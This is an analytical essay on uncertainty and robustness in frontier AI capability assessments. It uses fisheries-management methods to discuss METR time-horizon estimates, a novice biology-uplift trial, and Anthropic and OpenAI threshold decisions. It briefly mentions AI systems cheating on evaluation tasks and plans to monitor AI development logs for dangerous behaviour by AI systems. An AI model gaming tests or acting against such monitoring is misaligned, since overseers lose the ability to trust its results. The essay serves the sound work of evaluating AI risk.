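| Uncertainty (σ) | P* = 0.45 | P* = 0.40 | P* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 9,558 t | 9,128 t | 7,844 t |
| 0.72 | 9,135 t | 8,333 t | 6,153 t |
| 1.44 | 8,345 t | 6,943 t | 3,786 t |

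Scientists estimate σ, which is a question of fact, and managers decide how much risk to accept when they choose P*. The approach separates these two jobs, which are easily confused. It also gives the fleet a reason to support better data, since a smaller σ allows a larger catch.

A single assessment's standard error is usually too small to serve as σ, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of specification. Scientists on the American Pacific coast instead compared successive assessments of the same fish stocks. These assessments differed in their modelling choices as well as their data, and comparing them gave the value of 0.36. The regional council later raised it to 0.5 for its best-studied stocks.

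The margins can still be small. At σ = 0.36 and P* = 0.45, the catch is only 4.4% below the estimated limit, while the older stock estimates that Edgar and colleagues examined were 11.5% too high on average. The formula also assumes that the uncertainty has a single peak. The 2020 results for eastern Pacific bigeye fell into two groups, one well above the reference point and one well below it, so no value of σ would have described the disagreement.

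An AI assessor can use the same formula to decide how far below a capability threshold to act. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and the assessor wants to act once there is a 10% chance that the true horizon is longer. For Opus 4.6, a sampling error of a factor of two in either direction corresponds to a σ of 0.35. Adding the variance across the 16 specifications raises σ to 0.44. The assessor should then act when the estimate reaches 10 × e^(−0.44 × 1.28), or about 5.7 hours. With sampling error alone, it would act at 6.4 hours.

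If all 16 specifications are equally credible, there is about a 24% chance that the true horizon exceeds 10 hours, so this rule would require safeguards even though 13 of the 16 results are below the threshold.

### Testing the rule instead of the estimate

A P* margin protects one year's decision. Management strategy evaluation tests a rule for making decisions year after year, including how well the rule recovers from its own mistakes. The analysts

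1. agree with managers on measurable aims, such as a 70% chance of rebuilding a stock by a certain year,
2. build many simulated fish populations, each consistent with past data but with different values for uncertain constants such as natural mortality,
3. write candidate rules that turn survey results into a catch limit,
4. simulate each rule on each population for decades, giving it only imperfect survey data and removing the catch it allows, and
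5. keep a rule that meets the aims acceptably in most of the populations.

A fishery rule that cuts catches when survey estimates fall can work whether the stock is large and unproductive or small and productive, so managers don't have to decide which is true.

Southern bluefin tuna is the best-known international case. In 2011, when the spawning stock was at about 5% of its unfished level, the commission that manages the species adopted a rule based on longline catch rates and an aerial survey of young fish. It wanted a 70% chance of the stock reaching 20% of its unfished level by 2035. The annual catch limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647 tonnes in 2018, and the 2020 assessment put the stock at about 20%. There was no comparison stock without the rule, so some of the recovery may be due to good years for young fish.

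The commission took nine years to reach that point. It began the work in 2002 and chose a rule in 2005, but evidence then emerged of large unreported catches going back many years. The analysts had fitted their simulated populations to false catch records, so they had to start again. The rule the commission eventually adopted depended on the aerial survey, and when the survey ended, the commission needed a new rule, which it adopted in 2019.

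The unreported catches also illustrate the main criticism, that simulations test a rule only against the possibilities someone thought to include. In 2009 the fisheries scientists Marie-Joëlle Rochet and Jake Rice asked whether the method was "ignorance disguised as mathematics". They were concerned that analysts seldom know the underlying distributions well enough to calculate the risk of rare outcomes. This is a strong objection to quoting a simulated 5% risk of collapse as a fact, but a weaker one to using simulations to reject rules, because a rule that fails in simulated populations is unlikely to be safe in the real one.

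A small version for AI needs only arithmetic. Suppose a capability doubles either every four months or every six, and the tests either measure it accurately or underestimate it by a third. Safeguards start as soon as a test result reaches the trigger. The table shows the highest level the true capability could reach before safeguards start, as a multiple of the threshold.

| Rule | 6-month doubling, accurate tests | 6-month doubling, low tests | 4-month doubling, accurate tests | 4-month doubling, low tests |
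|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 6 months, act at the threshold | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Test every 6 months, act at half the threshold | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Test every 6 months, act at a quarter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Test every 3 months, act at half | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Acting at the threshold fails in all four cases, even with accurate tests, because the capability keeps growing between tests. The last two rules both perform fairly well, but the first starts safeguards earlier than the second, which requires more testing. With accurate tests and a six-month doubling time, acting at a quarter of the threshold starts safeguards 6 to 12 months before they are needed. Testing twice as often and acting at half the threshold starts them only 3 to 6 months early.

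### A trial with 153 novices

A capability assessment can also measure how much an AI system helps people, and even a well-designed study of this kind may leave a decision open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

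The registered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests of whether AI helped.

| Analysis | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
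| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Typical task, pooled Bayesian estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | – |

(The two upper limits of 2.62 are a coincidence.)

On the primary endpoint the AI group did slightly worse, but so few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

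The crossing test is easy to apply to the cell-culture result. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders moves the p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. One more success in the AI group would also do this, lowering the p-value for all participants to about 0.04. Analysing everyone is safer, because AI access could have affected who kept attending. But when one participant's outcome can change whether a result is statistically significant, its significance or non-significance shouldn't carry much weight.

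Hong and colleagues added the pooled estimate after finding that few people had completed the tasks. It combines results from all five tasks, allows for differences between tasks and participants, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. Other statistical models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This supports a modest benefit, although the same people contributed to many of those steps.

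### Who has to prove what

A developer could report that the trial found no statistically significant effect, and a critic could reply that it did not rule out a large one. Both would be telling the truth, because the developer is comparing the data with zero uplift and the critic with an uplift big enough to matter. To choose between them, a decision-maker has to say how much uplift would matter and which side has the burden of proof.

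If the logarithm of the uplift is roughly normally distributed, the pooled interval gives these probabilities:

| Uplift per task that would matter | Probability that the true uplift is larger |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 2 times | 13% |
| 3 times | 1% |

Suppose an AI system counts as dangerous if its uplift is above twofold, and the standard of proof is 95%. If the probability of danger is 13%, a regulator who must prove danger fails. A developer who must prove safety also fails, because the probability of safety is 87%. The system therefore goes ahead if the regulator has the burden of proof, but needs safeguards if the developer has it. With a threefold threshold, the developer would meet the 95% standard.

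Both probabilities apply only to the systems and conditions of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems and specialised tools may help more. Many participants also made limited use of the AI systems, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

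*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind each evaluation and justify them to outside experts. Examples are the assumptions that the tests cover every route to harm and that they draw out the system's full ability. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. This would prevent a developer from presenting a weak test as evidence of safety. But Barnett and Thiergart also argue that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions, particularly for systems acting autonomously. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore halt frontier development whatever the test results. Some people would welcome that, but the halt would result from the state of the science rather than from anything measured about a particular system.

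A reviewer can also enforce a burden of proof without showing that a conclusion is false. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The first step of the crossing test is often the hardest in AI assessments, because developers define most of their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Many of the trial's participants fit that description, but the policy doesn't specify whether an uplift of 1.4 counts as significant help.

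OpenAI has dealt with such doubts by applying safeguards before it is sure they are needed. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, although it acknowledged lacking definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses similar wording for the three GPT-5.6 systems: "we are treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

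Uncertainty leads to safeguards at the High level, but at the next level up, Critical, failure to demonstrate an attack counts in favour of release. The system card concludes that the GPT-5.6 systems are below Critical in cybersecurity because they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. This is a weaker basis for a conclusion, since cyber results keep improving with larger token budgets and an attacker may try harder than a tester.

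OpenAI soon became more cautious at the Critical level too. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the system that did not meet stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, so the extra protection began more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for that classification.

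Because developers can apply the label "High" as a precaution, it can now describe both a system that has shown a dangerous capability and one that merely might have it. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether the danger has grown from one release to the next. Developers could fix this by publishing, for each threshold, which safeguards they are applying and how likely they think it is that the system has crossed it.

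### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its earlier threshold for automated research. In February 2026 the company determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It had already promised to publish reports on sabotage risk for all its more capable systems, rather than wait until one clearly crossed the threshold.

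One way to meet the current threshold is to double the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. The February version could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it did not.

The difference between the two readings is large. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because computing power also contributes to it. If experiments and researchers' labour contribute equally to better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before reaching the threshold. These figures depend on a very simple economic formula, but any formula in which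 researchers are only one input would produce a gap between the two readings.

Anthropic's policy also settles part of the choice of baseline. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the version in force since July compares the current pace with both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In the earlier example of growth at 8, then 15, then 28 index points a year, the second comparison makes 15 the baseline, not 8 or an average of the two. Specifying the baseline in advance stops anyone from choosing it later to get a particular verdict. Anthropic must still use judgement to estimate the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI.

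In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the figures there implied 1.97. A baseline 1.5% lower would have raised that to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version, called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR was right to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative, because "less than 2" was accurate but suggested a certainty that Anthropic did not have.

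METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. After METR's November estimate of 1.9 times, Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

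Anthropic announced its own decision in a stock-market filing on 10 November, saying it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this system did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single system and the other is about the company's overall rate of progress.

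The policy allows for this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". It is sensible to count expected progress, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened, and the simulated rules above show how damaging waiting can be. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing does not give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future systems among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

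Crossing the line has had few immediate consequences that outsiders can see. The April policy lists plans for this level, including logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

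### False alarms and misses

How much evidence to require before acting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an AI system is over the line, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of the harm that safeguards would have prevented. Acting is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F/(F + M).

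Given the trial's 13% chance of a twofold uplift, safeguards are worthwhile if a miss would do more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. For help with biological weapons, where a miss could contribute to a pandemic, few people would put the ratio as low as 6.7. The case for precaution is therefore strong even though the trial found no significant effect.

The formula is less useful when M is enormous. If a miss would cost a million times as much as a false alarm, the rule calls for safeguards at a probability of one in a million, and no capability test can measure a probability that small. Every system would trigger the alarm, and the assessment would no longer affect the decision. Decision-makers can avoid this by comparing particular safeguards. If M is 500, monitoring that costs 5 is worthwhile above a probability of about 1%, and a pause that costs 50 is worthwhile above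 about 9%. (This assumes that each would prevent all the harm. A measure that prevents only half of it needs roughly twice the probability.)

False alarms can also make people less safe. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but also interfere with harmless work. It argues that the model is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so blocking legitimate users would slow down defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument, but the harm to defenders is real. To reduce it, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model and reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted defenders. Measures like these make a false alarm less harmful, which justifies applying safeguards on weaker evidence.

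## Reporting robustness and reading someone else's report

An assessor who has worked through the steps above holds dozens of results, and readers usually see one of them. To judge that headline, they need six things:

1. the base specification, and the reason for choosing it
2. the alternatives the assessors ran, and any they considered but left out
3. the result under each alternative, in the same units as the headline
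4. the choice that moves the result most
5. whether any defensible alternative puts the result on the other side of the capability threshold
6. the data and code to run the analysis again, or a statement from an outsider who has done so.

The sentence "our results were robust to alternative specifications" can leave out a large effect. METR could truthfully have reported only that most reasonable variants of its analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 gave results inside the confidence interval. Readers would then not have learned that leaving out the public tasks cut the estimated time horizon by 40%.

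Even the base specification can get lost when a chart is copied. Nguyen and Fithian open with a reproduction of METR's chart, and a footnote explains that they drew it with one slope for all AI systems, which METR's headline figures don't use. In METR's check, the two methods' estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by more than three hours. The footnote is enough for a careful reader, but anyone who reuses the chart without it will present a different specification as METR's.

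### What the standards for AI reports require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist and the most detailed reporting standard for AI developers. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it, and two of its eight authors work at METR. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in the reports, often called system cards, that developers publish with a new AI system. It grades only the reporting, so a developer can score well by fully describing a poor test.

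Several items on the checklist match the list above. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how many runs the testers made, and how uncertain the scores are. It should give results under alternative test conditions, name the findings that would have falsified its conclusion, and say whether the developer registered them in advance. It should also describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

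The checklist has no item on choices that analysts make after the runs, such as which curve or weights to use. That omission is understandable for benchmark scores, which are often simple percentages, but would be a serious gap in a standard for time horizons. The checklist also doesn't cover alternatives that the developer tried but left out of the report. Suppose an AI system answers 62% of 500 biology questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 58% to 66%, and experts average 70%. The developer reruns the test with a reworded prompt, gets 64%, and reports both figures. It doesn't report a third set-up, in which the system scored 74% by drafting ten answers and picking the best. The report would satisfy the item on alternative conditions even though it omits the only result above the expert level.

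Publishing some details of a biological test could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for trade secrets.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes good practice among members, including repeated runs with varied prompts, comparisons between different ways of assessing the same AI system, and analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty. A developer that did all this would have most of the material for a sensitivity analysis. But the guidance is not binding, so each company decides whether outsiders see the material.

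The guidance also distinguishes kinds of assessment that have different weaknesses. One kind compares a new AI system with an older one already judged safe. Errors that affect both systems equally cancel out, so the report should concentrate on choices that could reverse their order. Another kind tests whether the system removes a "bottleneck" to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most influential choice may then be the experts' decision about which step is the bottleneck, and refitting the scores cannot test that decision. A third kind has people attempt a simulated attack with and without AI. It is most likely to fail because it has too few participants, as the trial with 153 novices nearly did.

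Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment. A developer can't size that margin sensibly without finding out how much its result changes under other specifications.

NIST, the American standards agency, published statistical guidance in 2026 that distinguishes an AI system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure usually has a wider interval because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. Many reports blur this useful distinction. However, both intervals measure only sampling error under a fixed specification.

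### Reviewers who can order new runs

Fisheries scientists rely less on checklists than on reviewers who can request further analysis. On the US Pacific coast, a review panel that includes independent experts normally examines a new stock assessment before the regional council uses it. The panel meets the assessment team for several days and can request new model runs. Under the council's terms of reference, the panel must put each request in writing, and its report lists every request with the reason and the team's response. The panel may not write a rival assessment or impose one on the team. If they still disagree at the end, the report records the disagreement.

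This procedure makes it much harder to vary only the harmless choices, because someone other than the analyst picks some of the alternatives. It also leaves a record of the runs that did not matter, which an analyst working alone tends to throw away.

The team then takes the largest source of uncertainty, uses it to define a low case and a high case on either side of the base, and projects the stock under several possible catches. The base case usually gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each. An invented example, showing the stock after ten years as a share of its unfished level:

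| Annual catch | Low case (25%) | Base case (50%) | High case (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tonnes | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 7,000 tonnes | 26% | 39% | 53% |
| 9,000 tonnes | 19% | 35% | 50% |

If a stock counts as overfished below 25%, a manager can see at once that only the largest catch leaves it overfished, and only in the low case. An AI assessor could present a threshold decision the same way, with possible safeguards in place of catches.

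| What a reader needs | STREAM checklist | Pacific coast fisheries review |
|---|---|---|
| Base specification and reason | Version tested, prompting methods, scoring, active safeguards | Base case, explained and reviewed |
| Alternatives run and left out | Alternative test conditions; no item on those left out | Sensitivity runs, plus every run the panel requested |
| Result under each | For test conditions only | Yes |
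| Choice that matters most | No item | Defines the low and high cases |
| Threshold | Results that would rule a capability in or out | Each catch under all three cases |
| Data and code | No item on analysis code; sensitive details go to a third party | Available to the panel |

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission had no such terms of reference for ensembles. Neubauer and colleagues recommended that each of its assessments include a standard table showing the probability of crossing each reference point, the quality of the data, the main uncertainties and their likely effects, and the research that would reduce those uncertainties. They also suggested reviewing the timetable, because analysts need time to examine uncertainty properly. This problem is worse for AI testers, who often work to a release date. The STREAM checklist therefore includes an item on how long the developer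 allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

The Commission's founding convention requires members to be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate", so they must respond to a wide range of results with more caution. A reporting format can't impose that duty on AI developers, who can publish a wide range of results and carry on as before.

METR's access to Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent to a fisheries review panel. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked at the company for the November assessment, and Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Unlike a fisheries panel's powers, this access depends on company policy. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

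METR has disclosed facts that help readers weigh that doubt. It takes no money from AI developers, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time. One co-author of the assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that a researcher who receives such an offer must withdraw. In May it also disclosed that some of its researchers have close friends or other personal connections at the companies it assesses. None of this shows that the result was biased, but it is a reason to want reviewers whose access doesn't depend on the company they review.

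### METR's update of November 2026

In METR's capability update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues put robustness checks in a separate section before the discussion. Appendices cover how they estimated task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizons, and the statistical modelling behind a second measure, the MCI. The title warns that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Readers therefore learn about the uncertainty before they reach the interpretation, which is better than the usual practice of leaving uncertainty to a closing paragraph on limitations.

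The update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That falls between two figures METR published in January, 131 days for the trend from 2023 and 89 days for the trend from 2024. The start date is therefore the first alternative to look for under the list above, because moving it from 2023 to 2024 changed the estimate by 42 days, while the update's figure is only about 21 days from either estimate.

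People who repeat a doubling time tend to leave out the start date of the trend behind it. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. METR's estimate in March 2025 was seven months. The figure near four months came later, from a trend that starts in 2023. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives about 11-fold growth, while a four-month one gives 64-fold.

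The new task suite is another choice to examine, because changing the tasks changes what the horizon measures. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for the three oldest systems, which strongly affect the slope because they lie furthest from the middle of the period. A cleaner test compares only systems that METR has run on both suites, as in the earlier Mohn's rho calculation.

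A second measure of capability can help if it has different weaknesses. If the MCI and the time horizon share runs, they share any scoring mistakes and undetected cheating, so agreement between them would not rule those errors out. The most useful checks would vary the factors that changed METR's earlier time-horizon estimates: the few long tasks on which the newest AI systems do best, the noise in the human times, the curve, and the rule for cheating.

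Which kinds of task an assessment includes may affect readers' conclusions more than any other modelling choice. METR found that progress had continued along its exponential trend on tasks that software can check. AI systems did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design a single evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him. Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over AI research needs both sets of results, and should not average them, because they measure different things.

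### An outside recheck

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's horizons, published nine days after the update, does well against the list. It uses METR's own analysis as the base. The alternatives all concern the human completion times, and the post gives the result for each. The code is public, with a note that AI wrote nearly all of it, so readers know where to look for mistakes.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons changed much more. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's own checks.

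For a 12-hour horizon, that would mean roughly 15 to 18 hours. Nearly all of METR's large alternatives for Opus 4.6 shortened its horizon, which made 12 hours look too high. This result weakens that inference but doesn't cancel it. If the effects multiplied, the private-task horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes would rise to between 9 hours 12 minutes and 10 hours 34 minutes, a range that includes a 10-hour threshold. Only a joint refit would show whether they multiply.

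ErnestScribbler also names a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data, and asks METR for what is missing. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and recent AI systems have longer horizons than the chart shows. If the people timed on the longest tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those timed on short ones, growth from 1 hour to 12 hours would really be from 1 hour to 18. That is 4.2 doublings instead of 3.6, which makes the doubling time 14% shorter. This untested choice could matter more to the trend than all the tested ones, and readers learn that only because the post lists what it left out.

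### Signs of a weak report

Poor sensitivity analysis is common even in established fields. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and judged that 42% had failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. In 2013, Saltelli and others proposed a related practice called sensitivity auditing, which also examines how people use the numbers. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks whether the statistical model answers the right question, and checks whether someone with an interest in the outcome has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty. Either distortion can help a developer, because understating uncertainty makes a safe verdict look firm and overstating it makes a worrying result look like noise.

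A report's robustness checks may mislead if none of them could have changed the result much. For example, a report on Opus 4.6 could remove the family weighting, drop the 66 shortest tasks, cap the longest at 8 hours, and correctly state that none of these changes moved the horizon by more than 15%. It would still have left out the three choices that matter most: the task set, the noise correction and the curve. A reader can often spot this by finding the part of the analysis with the least data behind it and seeing whether the report includes a check on that part.

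A range without reasons is hardly more useful. The 16 specifications for Opus 4.6 give between 5 and 12 hours, but that range alone doesn't show that the low end comes from private tasks only and the high end from all tasks. ErnestScribbler gives a reason for the largest shift in the reanalysis, a factor of 2.3, by relating it to how much one person's time typically differs from another's. A critic can then argue that a shared error of that size is unlikely, which they couldn't do with an unexplained range.

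An interval that covers only sampling error can mislead readers about which way an estimate is likely to be wrong, as well as by how much. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, with an estimate of 12 hours. The interval reaches much further above the estimate than below it, so a reader would worry mainly that the true horizon is far longer, but nearly all of METR's alternative specifications give a shorter one. The interval is also wider than the factor of two in each direction that the earlier safety-margin calculation assumed. With the published interval, an assessor who accepts a 10% risk of missing a 10-hour threshold would have to act at an estimate of about 4 hours, not 5.7.

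Some reports show only the alternatives whose results the developer liked. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of an AI system and tuned them to particular benchmarks, and that some have compared their systems with competitors' outdated scores. Selection alone can shift a result noticeably. If ten variants all have a true score of 60%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest measured score will average about 63.4% and the lowest about 56.6%. A developer advertising ability would want to show the highest score, while one reporting on danger would want to show the lowest. A dated list of planned specifications, or a count of everything tried, protects against selection in either direction.

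Withheld evidence is the hardest fault to assess from outside, because the reader can't tell whether it would have changed the verdict. Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment are the clearest recent case. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by stating that it was free to share its own main conclusions about risk. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still can't rerun the analysis.

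OpenAI published a study of its own research the same month, using what Mother Jones described as richer data. On a measure similar to the one behind METR's twofold estimate, it found only a small increase in its AI systems' rate of progress. Both results could be right, since they concern different companies. Outsiders can examine the reasons for the smaller figure more closely than those for the larger one, although the larger one has caused far more alarm.

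### A one-page table for Claude Opus 4.6

Most of the entries below take only a few words to write once the analysis is done. The weakest entry is the reason for the base specification, because METR's standard curve keeps AI systems comparable over time but a curve with a common slope predicts held-out results better. The entry on failed human attempts is an outside estimate for METR's horizons in general, applied here to this one system. The other results in the table are METR's or follow from METR's results by arithmetic. A reader who doubts one of the statistical choices can change it in METR's public code and refit the curve.

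| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | 50% horizon of 11 h 59 min on 228 tasks, mostly in software |
| Question answered | How long are the tasks that the AI system completes within the rules half the time? |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Base specification | All tasks; logistic curve with its own slope; human times treated as exact; square-root family weights; cheating counts as failure |
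| Reason for the base | METR's standing method, which keeps AI systems comparable |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise in task lengths removed | About 7 h 10 min to 9 h |
| Another curve | As low as about 7 h 50 min; about 8 h 20 min with a common slope |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | About 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min |
| No family weighting, or 66 shortest tasks dropped | Within 10% of the base |
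| Failed human attempts counted | About 15 to 18 h |
| Task set, noise and curve varied together | 5 h 9 min to 11 h 56 min across 16 specifications |
| Left out | Other scaffolds and token limits, which need new runs; other rules for cheating; a local-average curve that sometimes never crossed 50% |
| Choice that matters most | Whether to include the public tasks, above all five long research problems |
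| Capability threshold | Anthropic defines its thresholds in words. For a line at 10 hours, 3 of the 16 specifications are above it; at 5 hours, all 16 are |
| Evidence that would narrow the range | Private research problems of the same type; human timings for more tasks of eight hours or longer |
| Data and code | Public, though most of the tasks themselves are private |
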